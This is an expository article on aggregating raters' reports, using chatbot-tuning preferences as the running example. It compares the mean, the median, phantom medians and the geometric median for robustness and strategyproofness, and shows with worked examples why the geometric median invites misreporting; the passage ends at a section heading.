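# Robust and strategyproof aggregation of raters' reports: medians and geometric medians

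## Reports, ideal points and two kinds of protection

An aggregation rule, such as the average or the median, is a function that takes reports from several people and returns one outcome. Committees and panels of judges have long needed such rules, and AI developers now need them too, since they train and test their systems on the opinions of many people. Whoever picks the rule may want two protections. Robustness means that a few wild reports cannot move the outcome far. Strategyproofness means that nobody gets a better outcome by misreporting. When each report is a single number, the median gives both. When each report is several numbers, the median has two natural generalisations. The geometric median is robust but not strategyproof, while the coordinate-wise median is both, with some loss in the quality of the outcome.

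Suppose a company asks three people how it should change the caution and detail of its chatbot's answers. Each person sends two numbers, the first for caution and the second for detail, where 0 means no change, 1 means one step more and −1 means one step less. Ann wants no change, (0, 0). Ben wants one more step of caution, (1, 0). Cai wants one more step of detail, (0, 1). The company can adopt only one setting.

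Real exercises are larger. For *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rate criteria for chatbot answers from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), then scored answers using the mean ratings. Each report in the *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024) holds several numbers, because annotators graded AI answers on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Up to five annotators graded each sample, and the developers kept only the three whose grades agreed most.

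### The model

There are n raters, where a rater (also called a voter, agent, annotator or worker) is any person or system whose report enters the aggregate. Rater i has an ideal point tᵢ, the outcome i likes most, and sends a report xᵢ, which may differ from tᵢ. Both are lists of d numbers, with d = 2 in the example of Ann, Ben and Cai. The rule f turns the reports into one outcome f(x₁, …, xₙ), and rater i wants to minimize the straight-line distance ‖f(x₁, …, xₙ) − tᵢ‖.

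Economists call such preferences Euclidean. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits the ideal point to Bennett and Hays (1960). It also mentions an older interpretation with the same mathematics, in which residents want a public facility as close to their homes as possible. Much of the theory is therefore called facility location.

The distance assumption is strong. As Jia (2026) points out in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, it means that a rater's ideal point determines their whole ranking of outcomes. Ann, for example, must dislike one unwanted step of caution exactly as much as one unwanted step of detail, which many real raters would not. Plain distance is the standard starting point, but El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, also analyse raters who care more about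 some directions than others.

An ideal point can also be a belief instead of a wish. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recounts that in 1907 Francis Galton published guesses of an ox's weight by some 800 visitors to an agricultural fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198 pounds. The model fits any visitor who wants the group's estimate to be close to their own guess.

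### Robustness: a few raters who may report anything

Galton's crowd also shows why robustness matters. Dietrich and List observe that a few entries of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median but would have shifted the average. The effect is the same whether such entries come from slips of the pen, faulty software or sabotage. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it might send anything at all, whatever the motive.

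The usual measure is the breakdown point, which dates back to the statistician Frank Hampel's work in 1968. For a finite list of n reports, Davies and Gather (2007) define it in *The Breakdown Point* as k/n, where k is the smallest number of reports whose replacement can move the outcome without limit. For the mean, k is 1. For the median of numbers, k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, so someone would have to replace 51 of 101 raters' reports to move the outcome without limit.

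Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices*, showed that no translation-equivariant rule has a higher breakdown point than the median. A rule is translation-equivariant if its outcome shifts by v whenever all reports shift by v. If two of four raters add the same enormous vector v to their reports, subtracting v from all four reports gives a second list. This list also differs from the original in only two places, because the first pair's reports are back where they began and the other pair's have moved. By translation equivariance, the outcomes of the two lists differ by exactly v, so at least one must lie far from the original outcome. Since v can be as large as we like, half the raters can move the outcome arbitrarily far under any such rule.

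The breakdown point distinguishes finite damage from infinite damage but does not measure how large the finite damage can be. Jia's "bounded individual influence" is an equally weak requirement. It limits one rater to a bounded set of outcomes, but the bound may depend on the other reports. If two others report 0 and 1,000, a third rater can put the median anywhere between them. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) set a stronger requirement, a single cap L on the effect of dropping any one rater, whatever the reports. Neither the mean nor the median has such a cap. The median protects well when the honest reports are close together and rather poorly when they are far apart.

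### Strategyproofness: self-interested raters, possibly all of them

Robustness depends on most reports being reliable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast their work with research on Byzantine learning, which usually assumes an honest majority. They suppose instead that every rater wants to pull the outcome towards their own target. An honest majority can then no longer be assumed, but a rule can still protect the outcome if it makes honesty each rater's best policy.

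The condition is an inequality. Write x₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except rater i. In Jia's notation a rule is strategyproof if

‖a − f(a, x₋ᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖a − f(b, x₋ᵢ)‖

for every rater i, every ideal point a, every alternative report b and every x₋ᵢ. On the left is the rater's distance to the outcome after an honest report, and on the right the distance after reporting b instead. The words "every x₋ᵢ" carry a lot of weight. They include cases where the other raters are themselves lying, so a rater need not guess what the others are up to. The condition covers one rater at a time, however, and does not rule out gains for a group that misreports together.

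Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite two cases of misreporting, neither of which involves people who rate AI answers. Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan explain as a bid for more influence on a platform's combined forecast. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, have given false answers to screening questions to reach better-paid work. The forecasters are closer to the model here, because the workers wanted admission to a task rather than a particular aggregate. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that annotators are strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", which is a reasonable assumption to design for.

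### The menu

Both protections can be described in terms of a rater's menu. Rater i's menu is the set of outcomes that i can produce by varying their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. The other raters' reports determine the menu, and rater i's report determines only which outcome on it results. The menu is also called an option set. *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton, 2012) describes it as a coalition's scope of influence and traces the technique to Laffond in 1980 and to Barberà and Peleg in 1990.

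*A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always yields a point of the rater's menu that is nearest to the rater's ideal point.* To see why, suppose the rater's ideal point is a. As b runs through all possible reports, f(b, x₋ᵢ) runs through the whole menu, so the inequality above holds for every b exactly when no point of the menu is closer to a than f(a, x₋ᵢ). Since f(a, x₋ᵢ) is itself on the menu, this means it is a nearest point. If several points tie for nearest, the rule may return any of them. This result is the spatial form of a fact that *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) calls well established: a truthful rule gives each voter the best element of that voter's option set.

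This gives a quick check for strategyproofness. If y is on a rater's menu, a rater whose ideal point is y can get exactly y with some report, so the honest report y must also produce y. A rule that fails this check at even one menu point is not strategyproof.

The mean provides neither kind of protection. With Ben at (1, 0) and Cai at (0, 1), Ann's honest report gives a mean of (1/3, 1/3), but if she reports (−1, −1), the mean is (0, 0), her ideal point. In general, a rater can make the mean of n reports equal any point y by reporting n·y minus the sum of the other reports. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding recipe for weighted averages and concludes that no linear combination of reports withstands even one Byzantine participant. The mean's menu is therefore the whole space, which is the worst possible result for robustness. The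 mean is also not strategyproof, because every rater can move it to their own ideal point, and an honest report will rarely do that.

A scale with end points limits the first failure. Suppose 17 raters, roughly the average number per prompt in CoVal, rate a criterion from −10 to 10. One rater can then shift the mean by at most 20/17, or about 1.2 points. Raters still have an incentive to misreport, because a rater who finds the mean too low gains by overstating. This calculation is not evidence that anyone in CoVal did so.

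A rule can also provide one of the two protections without the other. Suppose three raters have reported the numbers 2, 6 and 10, and a fourth has the ideal point 4.

| Rule | Fourth rater's menu | Outcome if the fourth rater reports 4 | Menu point nearest to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | the whole line | 5.5 | 4 |
| Minimum | everything up to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Midpoint of the two middle reports | from 4 to 8 | 5 | 4 |
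| Lower of the two middle reports | from 2 to 6 | 4 | 4 |

Jia gives the minimum as an example of a rule that is strategyproof but not robust. The fourth rater always gets the nearest available point by reporting honestly, but the menu extends to minus infinity, so one hostile rater can make the outcome as low as they like. The midpoint rule, the textbook median for an even number of reports, is robust but not strategyproof. Its menu is short, so a single rater can do little harm, but the fourth rater can change the outcome from 5 to the 4 they want by reporting 2. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note the same failure with only two raters. Taking the lower of the two middle reports instead makes the rule strategyproof, and from here on "median" means that value whenever n is even.

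Robustness depends on how large the menus are, and strategyproofness on which point of the menu a truthful report selects. Shrinking a menu does not by itself make honesty a rater's best strategy. The same distinction applies to groups, with a joint menu consisting of all the outcomes that k raters can bring about together. The breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k at which some joint menu becomes unbounded. A rule that ignores all reports and always returns (0, 0) has one-point menus, so it trivially provides both protections. The interesting rules also respect agreement, returning y when all raters report y.

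### Two medians for reports of several numbers

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Ann, Ben and Cai report 0, 1 and 0 for caution, and 0, 0 and 1 for detail. Both medians are 0, so the outcome is (0, 0) and the company changes nothing.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the reports, ‖z − x₁‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖. It is unique unless all the reports lie on one line. Ben and Cai are mirror images of each other here, so z has the form (s, s), and the sum to minimise is

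√2·s + 2·√(2s² − 2s + 1).

Setting the derivative to zero and squaring gives 6s² − 6s + 1 = 0. The root that solves the original equation is s = (3 − √3)/6, so the geometric median is about (0.211, 0.211). The company adds about a fifth of a step each of caution and detail. The three distances sum to about 1.93, compared with exactly 2 for the coordinate-wise median.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the geometric median as a balance of forces. Each rater pulls the outcome towards their report with one unit of force, whatever the distance, and the outcome rests where the pulls cancel. At (0.211, 0.211), the directions to the three reports are 120 degrees apart, the only arrangement in which three unit forces cancel. Because a distant report pulls no harder than a near one, a minority of raters cannot drag the outcome arbitrarily far from the majority's reports. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw proved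 that the geometric median reaches the ceiling on the breakdown point. The coordinate-wise median reaches it too, because each of its coordinates is an ordinary median. With three raters, no single report can move the outcome of either rule arbitrarily far.

A rater can sometimes move the geometric median closer to their ideal point by misreporting that point, which changes the direction of their pull. They cannot do this with the coordinate-wise median. On a line, both rules return the ordinary median, because every pull is to the left or right and the pulls balance where as many raters pull one way as the other.

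## Why the median on a line is both robust and strategyproof

On a line, the median is both robust and strategyproof because of the shape of its menus. Suppose four raters have reported 2, 5, 6 and 9. The median of all five reports will be 5 if the fifth rater reports below 5, 6 if they report above 6, and their own report if it is between 5 and 6. Their menu is therefore the interval [5, 6]. If their ideal point is 8, any report of 6 or more gives them 6 and any lower report gives them something worse, so they cannot do better than reporting 8.

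The same reasoning works for any odd number of raters. Write n = 2m + 1 and sort the other raters' reports as y₁ ≤ … ≤ y₂ₘ. When the remaining rater reports x, the median is

min{yₘ₊₁, max{yₘ, x}}.

This operation is called a clamp. It leaves x unchanged if x lies between yₘ and yₘ₊₁, and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of that interval. The interval is the menu, and the clamp always returns the point in it nearest to x. An honest report therefore yields the menu point nearest to the rater's true value, which is the condition for strategyproofness.

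The median is robust because the interval has two finite ends. A rater who reports 9,000 has no more effect than one who reports 9. The average lacks this property. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter in a biography of Galton, quotes him as saying that it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

A group of raters has a wider menu than a single rater. If k raters act together and the others report h₁ ≤ … ≤ hₙ₋ₖ, the group can produce any outcome from hₘ₊₁₋ₖ to hₘ₊₁. For example, if three of five raters report 2, 5 and 6, the other two can put the median anywhere in [2, 6]. As long as k is at most m, both endpoints are reports from raters outside the group, so the group cannot move the median outside the range of those reports. When k = m + 1, neither endpoint exists and the group can produce any outcome on the line.

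### Why preferences need a single peak but not symmetry

The argument so far assumes that raters care only about distance, but it also works under the weaker condition that their preferences are single-peaked. This means that each rater has one best point on the line, and outcomes get worse farther from it on either side. The two sides need not match, so a rater with ideal point 8 might find 9 far worse than 2.

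Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves that clamping a rater's ideal point to a closed interval gives the best point in that interval for every single-peaked preference. If the interval contains the ideal point, the clamp returns it. Otherwise, the interval lies on one side of the ideal point, where all raters with that ideal point rank outcomes the same way, from nearest to farthest. The rater never has to weigh an overshoot against an undershoot, so it doesn't matter which they dislike more. Someone who tolerates too much caution in a chatbot but hates too little can still safely report their ideal level.

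The argument fails if a rater's preferences have a second peak. Suppose the numbers measure the length of a chatbot's answers and the fifth rater reads them on a phone. This rater likes 8 best, because it allows a full explanation, and 5 second best, because it is the longest answer that fits on the screen. They dislike 6, which doesn't fit and still explains little. If the others report 2, 5, 6 and 9, an honest report of 8 makes the median 6, while a report of 5 makes it 5, which the rater prefers. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, show that under the ordinary median, any rater with a unique best point but without single-peaked preferences can gain by lying for some reports by the others.

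### The trap with an even number of raters

When the number of raters is even, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports lets a rater gain by misreporting. In a two-rater example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the reports are 0 and 1, so the outcome is 1/2. If the rater at 0 reports −1 instead, the outcome is 0, which is what that rater wants.

The midpoint rule is not strategyproof, because a rater who shifts a middle report moves the midpoint only half as far. Suppose there are n = 2m raters, with m at least 2, and one reports x while the others report y₁ ≤ … ≤ y₂ₘ₋₁. When x lies between yₘ₋₁ and yₘ₊₁, the rule returns (x + yₘ)/2. The menu is still a bounded interval, but an honest report gives an outcome halfway between the rater's ideal point and yₘ, even when the ideal point is on the menu. The rater can correct for this by exaggerating. With only two raters, the midpoint is the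 mean, so the rule is not robust either.

When the number of reports is even, the rule can always take the lower middle report. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) describes this as adding a report at minus infinity. The number of reports is then odd, so the clamp argument applies again. Always taking the upper middle report works the same way, with the added report at plus infinity.

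When the number of reports is even, the choice between the lower and upper middle reports has to be fixed in advance. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, warn that a rule need not be strategyproof if this choice depends on the reports. Suppose the rule takes whichever middle report is closer to the mean. With reports 0, 4, 6 and 14, the mean is 6, so the outcome is 6. The rater at 0 can report −10, which lowers the mean to 3.5 and the outcome to 4. Duncan Black, who developed the theory of single-peaked voting in 1948, instead let one of the voters break ties, according to Weymark. This is equivalent to counting that voter's report twice, so it is strategyproof but gives one person extra weight.

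The extra report can also be finite. If the designer adds a fixed report of 1/2 to the reports 0 and 1, the median is 1/2, the same as the midpoint. But the rater at 0 can now obtain only outcomes in [1/2, 1], and so cannot improve on 1/2 by lying. The drawback is that the extra report stays fixed when the raters' reports change. If the two raters report 10 and 11, the outcome is 10 rather than the midpoint, 10.5.

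### Moulin's theorem and phantoms

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that adding fixed reports of this kind produces every rule with a few natural properties. Later authors called the fixed reports phantoms, as if they came from imaginary voters. Weymark gives the theorem in this form:

*Suppose n raters may have any single-peaked preferences on a line. A rule is strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto efficient exactly when its outcome is the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed phantoms, each of which may be a number or plus or minus infinity.*

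Anonymous means that swapping two raters' reports never changes the outcome. Pareto efficient means that no other outcome would be better for every rater, which on a line means that the outcome lies between the lowest and the highest ideal point. Moulin also assumed that the rule uses only the raters' ideal points, but later work showed that this follows from the other conditions. If we keep this assumption and drop efficiency, the theorem allows n + 1 phantoms. Rules that ignore the raters then qualify, because if all n + 1 phantoms sit at the same number, they outnumber the n reports and the median is always that number.

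Phantom rules are strategyproof because, to a rater, a phantom is just another fixed report, so the rule still clamps the rater's report to an interval. Proving that no other rule qualifies is harder. Here is an outline of the argument on a scale from 0 to 10.

1. Menus have no gaps. If a rater could get 3 or 7 but nothing in between, one person with ideal point 5 might prefer 3 and another might prefer 7. A rule that uses only ideal points cannot satisfy both. Each menu is therefore an interval, and the rule clamps each report to it.
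2. Because of the clamp, any report above the outcome can move up to 10, and any report below it can move down to 0, without changing the outcome.
3. Let αₖ be the outcome when k raters report 10 and the rest report 0. Take any list of reports with outcome z, where p reports lie above z and r reports equal z. After the moves in step 2, sending the r reports to 0 cannot raise the outcome, and sending them to 10 cannot lower it. So αₚ ≤ z ≤ αₚ₊ᵣ.
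4. Now combine the n reports with α₁, …, αₙ₋₁. At least n of these 2n − 1 numbers are no greater than z, and at least n are no less than z. So z is their median.

A designer can also use the proof to choose phantoms. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains, following William Thomson, the designer only has to decide the outcome in the extreme cases. With three raters, α₁ is the outcome when one rater wants 10 and two want 0, and α₂ is the outcome when two want 10 and one wants 0. These two choices determine the outcome in all other cases.

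Phantoms in the interior of a scale can make the rule resemble the mean. On a scale from 0 to 1, the survey describes a rule with phantoms at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. Suppose four of five raters report 0, 0, 1 and 1. Under the ordinary median, the fifth rater's menu is the whole scale. With phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the menu is [0.4, 0.6], the same as under the mean. But a rater with ideal point 0.6 has to report 1 to get 0.6 from the mean, while the phantom rule returns 0.6 for an honest report. In general, one rater can move the result of this phantom rule by at most 1/n of the scale, the same limit as for the mean.

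The theorem requires the rule to be strategyproof for every single-peaked preference. More rules are strategyproof if all raters care only about the outcome's distance from their preferred value. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) characterizes these rules as phantom medians that may also have certain jumps. For example, one such rule returns 0 if most reports are nearer to 0 than to 10, and returns 10 otherwise. A rater at 4 who cares only about distance prefers 0, and an honest report counts towards 0. A rater at 4 who minds low outcomes much more than high ones would prefer 10, and could help to get it by reporting 9.

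Jumps like these are useful when only some outcomes are feasible, but this rule returns 0 or 10 even if everyone reports 5. Jia proves that when raters care only about distance, a strategyproof rule that returns the shared report whenever all raters agree must be continuous, so it cannot have such jumps.

### Groups that misreport together

The median is also group strategyproof, meaning that no set of raters can misreport together so that every member gains. Suppose the five ideal points are 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so the median of honest reports is 6. The raters at 8 and 9 would like a higher outcome, but whatever they report, the reports of 2, 5 and 6 keep the median at 6 or below. To raise it, they would need one of the other three raters to misreport too, and that rater would be worse off because the outcome would move further from their ideal point.

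For the general proof, let z be the median when the members of a group report honestly, and suppose that a joint misreport raises the median and benefits every member. Each member's ideal point must then be above z. At least m + 1 of the 2m + 1 reports are at or below z, so these all come from outsiders. Those reports do not change, so the median cannot rise above z, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with the directions reversed covers a joint misreport that lowers the median.

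The result extends to all of Moulin's rules, because a rule for single-peaked preferences is strategyproof exactly when it is group strategyproof, as Weymark notes. The coordinate-wise median is not group strategyproof in two or more dimensions. On a line, the median also minimizes the total distance to the ideal points, as the survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) records, so requiring strategyproofness does not increase that distance.

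Group strategyproofness assumes that a group knows what its misreport will achieve. In *Robust Median Voter Rules*, Kivinen and Tumennasan (2025) show that groups may vote insincerely under phantom medians if their members hold different beliefs and can commit to a deal. For example, suppose that Dana wants 2, Eli wants 8, and neither knows what a third rater will report. Dana expects a report of 9, which would make the honest median 8. Eli expects a report of 1, which would make the honest median 2. If both agree to report 5, the outcome is 5 whatever the third rater reports, and each expects to be better off, although at most one of their predictions can be right. Such a deal requires raters to communicate, as members of an organised campaign could.

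### Strategyproof rules that are not robust

Moulin's family also contains rules with almost no robustness. If all n − 1 phantoms are at minus infinity, the median of the combined list is the lowest report. This minimum rule is strategyproof, but a single report can lower the outcome without limit.

The minimum can be a poor choice even when everyone is honest. Jia considers one rater at 0 and n − 1 raters at 1. The minimum is 0, which has a total distance of n − 1 to the raters, while an outcome of 1 would reduce that total to 1.

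The positions of the phantoms determine how robust a rule is. The table shows four choices for five raters, and all four rules are strategyproof.

| Positions of the four phantoms | Rule | Outcome for reports 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | Raters needed to move the outcome without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at −∞, two at +∞ | Median | 6 | 3 |
| Three at −∞, one at +∞ | Second-lowest report | 5 | 2 |
| All at −∞ | Minimum | 2 | 1 |
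| All at 4 | 4, unless all reports lie on one side of it | 4 | 5 |

When all phantoms are at 4, only all five raters together can move the outcome without limit. This rule can exceed the ceiling on the breakdown point for translation-equivariant rules because it is tied to a number that the designer picked. It also ignores most of what the raters report. If four raters report 100 and one reports 3, the outcome is still 4. A phantom rule is translation-equivariant only if every phantom is infinite, and it then returns the k-th smallest report for some fixed k. The smaller of k and n + 1 − k is the number of raters needed to move that report without limit, so the median is the most robust of these rules.

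Nakada and Yoshimura prove, without assuming strategyproofness, that for an odd number of raters the median is the only efficient rule that meets two robustness conditions. First, changing the lowest and highest reports must not affect the outcome if the reports between them stay the same. Second, a majority must never prefer another outcome, whatever single-peaked preferences lie behind the reported ideal points. The second condition resembles an argument in *Statistical Investigations* that a majority of voters will oppose any estimate other than the median as too low or too high. With an even number of raters, any choice between the two middle reports meets Nakada and Yoshimura's conditions, including choices that reward misreporting.

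## How a rater gains by misreporting to the geometric median

When each report is a single number, an honest report always gives a rater the nearest outcome on their menu. When reports contain several numbers, the geometric median still keeps each menu bounded, but an honest report often doesn't give the rater the nearest outcome on it. The balance of forces behind the rule explains why.

### Pulls of equal strength

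Imagine a board with one hole for each report. A separate string runs through each hole, the strings are tied together in a single knot on top of the board, and equal weights hang from their lower ends. Without friction, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median.

The mathematics matches the picture. The distance ‖z − x‖ grows fastest when z moves directly away from x, and it then grows by one unit for each unit moved. Its gradient is therefore a vector of length 1. The total distance is a convex function, so it is smallest exactly where the gradients cancel. If z does not coincide with any report, it is the geometric median exactly when

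(x₁ − z)/‖x₁ − z‖ + … + (xₙ − z)/‖xₙ − z‖ = 0.

Each term is one rater's pull. If z coincides with a report, that report's pull can have any direction and any length up to 1, so z is the geometric median when the other pulls sum to a vector of length at most 1.

A rater therefore gains nothing by exaggerating in the direction she already pulls the outcome. Goel and Hann-Caruthers note that a report can move along the ray from the outcome through that report without changing the outcome, as long as it does not pass the outcome. Ann's report of (−1, −1) would move the mean to her ideal point, but it lies on the same ray from (0.211, 0.211) as her ideal point, so it does not change the geometric median.

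The limit on the strength of each rater's pull also limits how far a colluding minority can move the outcome. Suppose k raters collude against h honest ones, with h larger than k. Far from the honest reports, the honest raters' pulls all point in nearly the same direction, and k opposing pulls are too few to cancel them. Let R be the distance from the honest raters' geometric median to the farthest honest report. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, adapting Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw's proof, show that the outcome stays within R/√(1 − k²/h²) of that median. If 40 of 100 raters collude, the limit is about 1.34R.

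A rater can still change the direction of their pull, which moves the outcome. Suppose Ann and Cai report honestly. If Ben also reports his ideal point, (1, 0), the outcome is 0.816 away from it. If he instead reports about (1, 0.15), pretending to want slightly more detail in the chatbot's answers, the outcome moves to (0.250, 0.291), which is 0.805 away from his ideal point. He gets more detail, which he dislikes, but also more caution, which matters more to him because the honest outcome was much further from his wishes on caution. Misreporting brings the outcome only about 1.4 percent closer to his ideal point.

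### Three raters, one of them far away

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example that has a larger gain and needs almost no calculation. Fay reports (0, 0). Gus reports a point so far to the right that his pull is practically horizontal wherever the outcome lies. Hana's ideal point is (0, 4).

The three pulls must again be 120 degrees apart. Since Gus pulls to the right, Fay must pull down and to the left, and Hana up and to the left. The outcome therefore lies on the fixed line that starts at Fay's report and rises to the right at 60 degrees. Hana's report determines only how far up this line the outcome is. If Hana reports (0, h), the outcome is (h/(2√3), h/2).

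| Hana's report | Outcome | Distance from the outcome to (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), her ideal point | (1.15, 2) | 2.31 |
| (−1.15, 6) | (1.15, 2) | 2.31 |
| (0, 6) | (1.73, 3) | 2.00 |
| (0, 8) | (2.31, 4) | 2.31 |

The report (−1.15, 6) lies on the ray from the honest outcome through (0, 4), so it has no effect. The report (0, 6) changes the direction of Hana's pull and brings the outcome closer. If she reports (0, 8), the outcome moves too far up the line and she loses everything she gained.

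The best outcome for Hana is the point of the line nearest to (0, 4), where a perpendicular from her ideal point meets the line. An honest report doesn't give her that point, because her pull meets the line at 60 degrees instead of 90. If the honest outcome is at distance D from her ideal point, the nearest point of the line is at distance D·sin 60°. Misreporting therefore reduces her distance by a factor of

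1/sin 60° = 2/√3 ≈ 1.15.

Hana's gain approaches this limit as Gus's report moves farther away. With Gus at (100, 0), the best misreport gives Hana a factor of 1.136, and with Gus at (1,000, 0) it gives 1.153.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit Kim and Roush (1984) with discovering that the geometric median is not strategyproof. In *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, Kim and Roush proved that every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule for points in the plane takes the median of each coordinate, possibly with phantoms and rotated axes. With an odd number of raters, the geometric median is continuous and anonymous but does not have this form, so some rater must be able to gain by misreporting. The argument does not show which rater can gain or by how much.

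### When an honest report is the best one

The menu explains which raters can gain. Fix all reports except one, and call the rater who sends that one the free rater. *The free rater's menu is the set of points where the other raters' pulls sum to a vector of length at most 1.*

No outcome outside the set is possible, because one rater cannot cancel a combined pull stronger than 1. The free rater can reach any point in the set by reporting it, since a report at the outcome can supply whatever pull of length up to 1 the balance requires. The same reasoning gives the joint menu of k raters, with k in place of 1. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) uses the same balance condition to study attacks on machine-learning systems that combine contributions by geometric median.

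So a free rater whose ideal point is on the menu gets it by reporting honestly. The geometric median passes the quick check for strategyproofness, which is whether reporting a menu point yields that point. But it is not strategyproof, because raters whose ideal points lie outside the menu can gain by misreporting.

For such a rater, the honest outcome z lies on the edge of the menu, where the others' combined pull has length exactly 1 and the rater's own pull cancels it. The rater's pull points from z straight toward the ideal point. *Honesty is optimal only if this pull is perpendicular to the edge of the menu*, because otherwise z is not the menu point nearest the ideal point. The rater can then misreport to move the outcome slightly along the edge, closer to the ideal point.

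The direction of the edge depends on how quickly the other raters' pulls change as the outcome moves. To derive the condition, let g(z) be the gradient, at z, of the total distance to the other raters' reports. This gradient is the reverse of their combined pull, so it equals the free rater's pull at the honest outcome. Let H(z) be the Hessian of the same total distance, the matrix of second derivatives that gives its curvature in every direction.

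1. The edge consists of the points where ‖g(z)‖² = 1.
2. A small step v changes g by about Hv, and so changes ‖g‖² by about 2(Hg)·v. A step along the edge leaves ‖g‖² unchanged, so the vector Hg is perpendicular to the edge.
3. The rater's pull is g. It is perpendicular to the edge only if Hg points in the same direction as g, which makes g an eigenvector of H.

In smooth cases, this condition means that a rater cannot gain by moving the outcome slightly along the menu's edge. If the menu is also convex, the condition guarantees that the honest outcome is the point on the menu nearest to the rater's true opinion.

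On a line, the condition always holds, because the menu is an interval and every pull is along the line. In the plane, it usually fails. Let c be the geometric median of the other reports alone, where their pulls balance. Near c, the gradient is about H·(z − c), with the Hessian H taken at c, so a small menu is approximately the ellipse ‖H·(z − c)‖ ≤ 1. Unless this ellipse is a circle, a pull is perpendicular to its edge only at the ends of its axes. Among raters whose ideal points are outside the menu, only those with ideal points on the extensions of the axes then have nothing to gain.

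Ann's menu is a lens with its tips at Ben's and Cai's reports. Her ideal point lies on the line that cuts the lens into mirror-image halves, so her pull meets the edge at a right angle and she cannot gain by misreporting. Ben's menu is a lens with its tips at Ann's and Cai's reports. His ideal point is off the corresponding line and his pull is 15 degrees from the perpendicular, so he can gain. Hana's pull is 30 degrees from the perpendicular, and 1/cos 30° is 2/√3, the factor already found for her.

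### Why no finite bound holds

If a pull could be at most 30 degrees away from the perpendicular, a designer might tolerate the failure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a weaker version of strategyproofness to ask whether some such limit exists. They call a rule α-strategyproof if it satisfies the inequality for strategyproofness with an extra factor of 1 + α on the right:

‖f(a, x₋ᵢ) − a‖ ≤ (1 + α)·‖f(b, x₋ᵢ) − a‖

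Lying then never shrinks a rater's distance to the outcome by more than a factor of 1 + α. Hana's example shows that the geometric median needs an α of at least 0.15. Their first theorem says that no value is large enough:

*There is no finite α for which the geometric median is α-strategyproof, even if the other raters' reports do not all lie on one line.*

The proof uses raters whose reports almost lie on a line. Equal numbers of them report the four corners of a long, thin rectangle, (−X, −1), (−X, 1), (X, −1) and (X, 1), where X is large. The raters form two groups that are far apart horizontally, though all of them nearly agree vertically. The pulls of the two groups cancel at the centre, (0, 0).

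A free rater can move the outcome much further horizontally than vertically. A report's pull keeps its direction when the outcome moves straight towards or away from that report, but turns when the outcome moves sideways. Since every corner lies almost directly to the left or right of the centre, a horizontal move barely turns the pulls and meets little resistance, while a vertical move turns all four pulls against it. The Hessian at the centre is a multiple of the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and X², so the menu is approximately an ellipse X² times as wide as it is tall.

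A rater whose pull is nearly horizontal then pulls almost along the menu's edge. The proof chooses the ideal point as follows.

1. Let the honest outcome be the point of the edge that lies in the direction (X³, 1) from the centre.
2. Applying the Hessian to (X³, 1) gives a multiple of (X³, X²), so the rater's pull points in the direction (X, 1).
3. Applying the Hessian again gives a multiple of (X, X²), so the perpendicular to the edge points in the direction (1, X).
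4. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 2X/(1 + X²), which approaches zero as X grows.

With X = 10, the ellipse is 100 times as wide as it is tall. The pull rises at about 6 degrees from the horizontal and the perpendicular at about 84 degrees, so they are almost 79 degrees apart. If the ideal point is close enough to the edge that the edge is nearly straight at that scale, the best misreport shrinks the rater's distance by a factor close to (1 + X²)/(2X), which is about 5. With X = 100, the factor is about 50.

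El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a more conservative lower bound. The true menu is only approximately an ellipse, so they have the rater report a point slightly inside the ellipse, which is certain to be on the menu. For a large enough crowd, the gain factor still exceeds (1 + X²)/(8X), which is about 1.26 for X = 10 and 12.5 for X = 100, and grows without limit as X increases.

In the chatbot example, suppose the horizontal axis is caution, on which the raters are split, and the vertical axis is detail, on which they nearly agree. The free rater wants somewhat more caution and slightly more detail than the honest outcome provides. Their best lie is to ask for less detail than they want. Because the outcome moves more easily on caution than on detail, they lose a little detail and gain caution. The lie also brings their report closer to the line where most other reports fall, so it need not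 look unusual.

### How much the theorem should worry a designer

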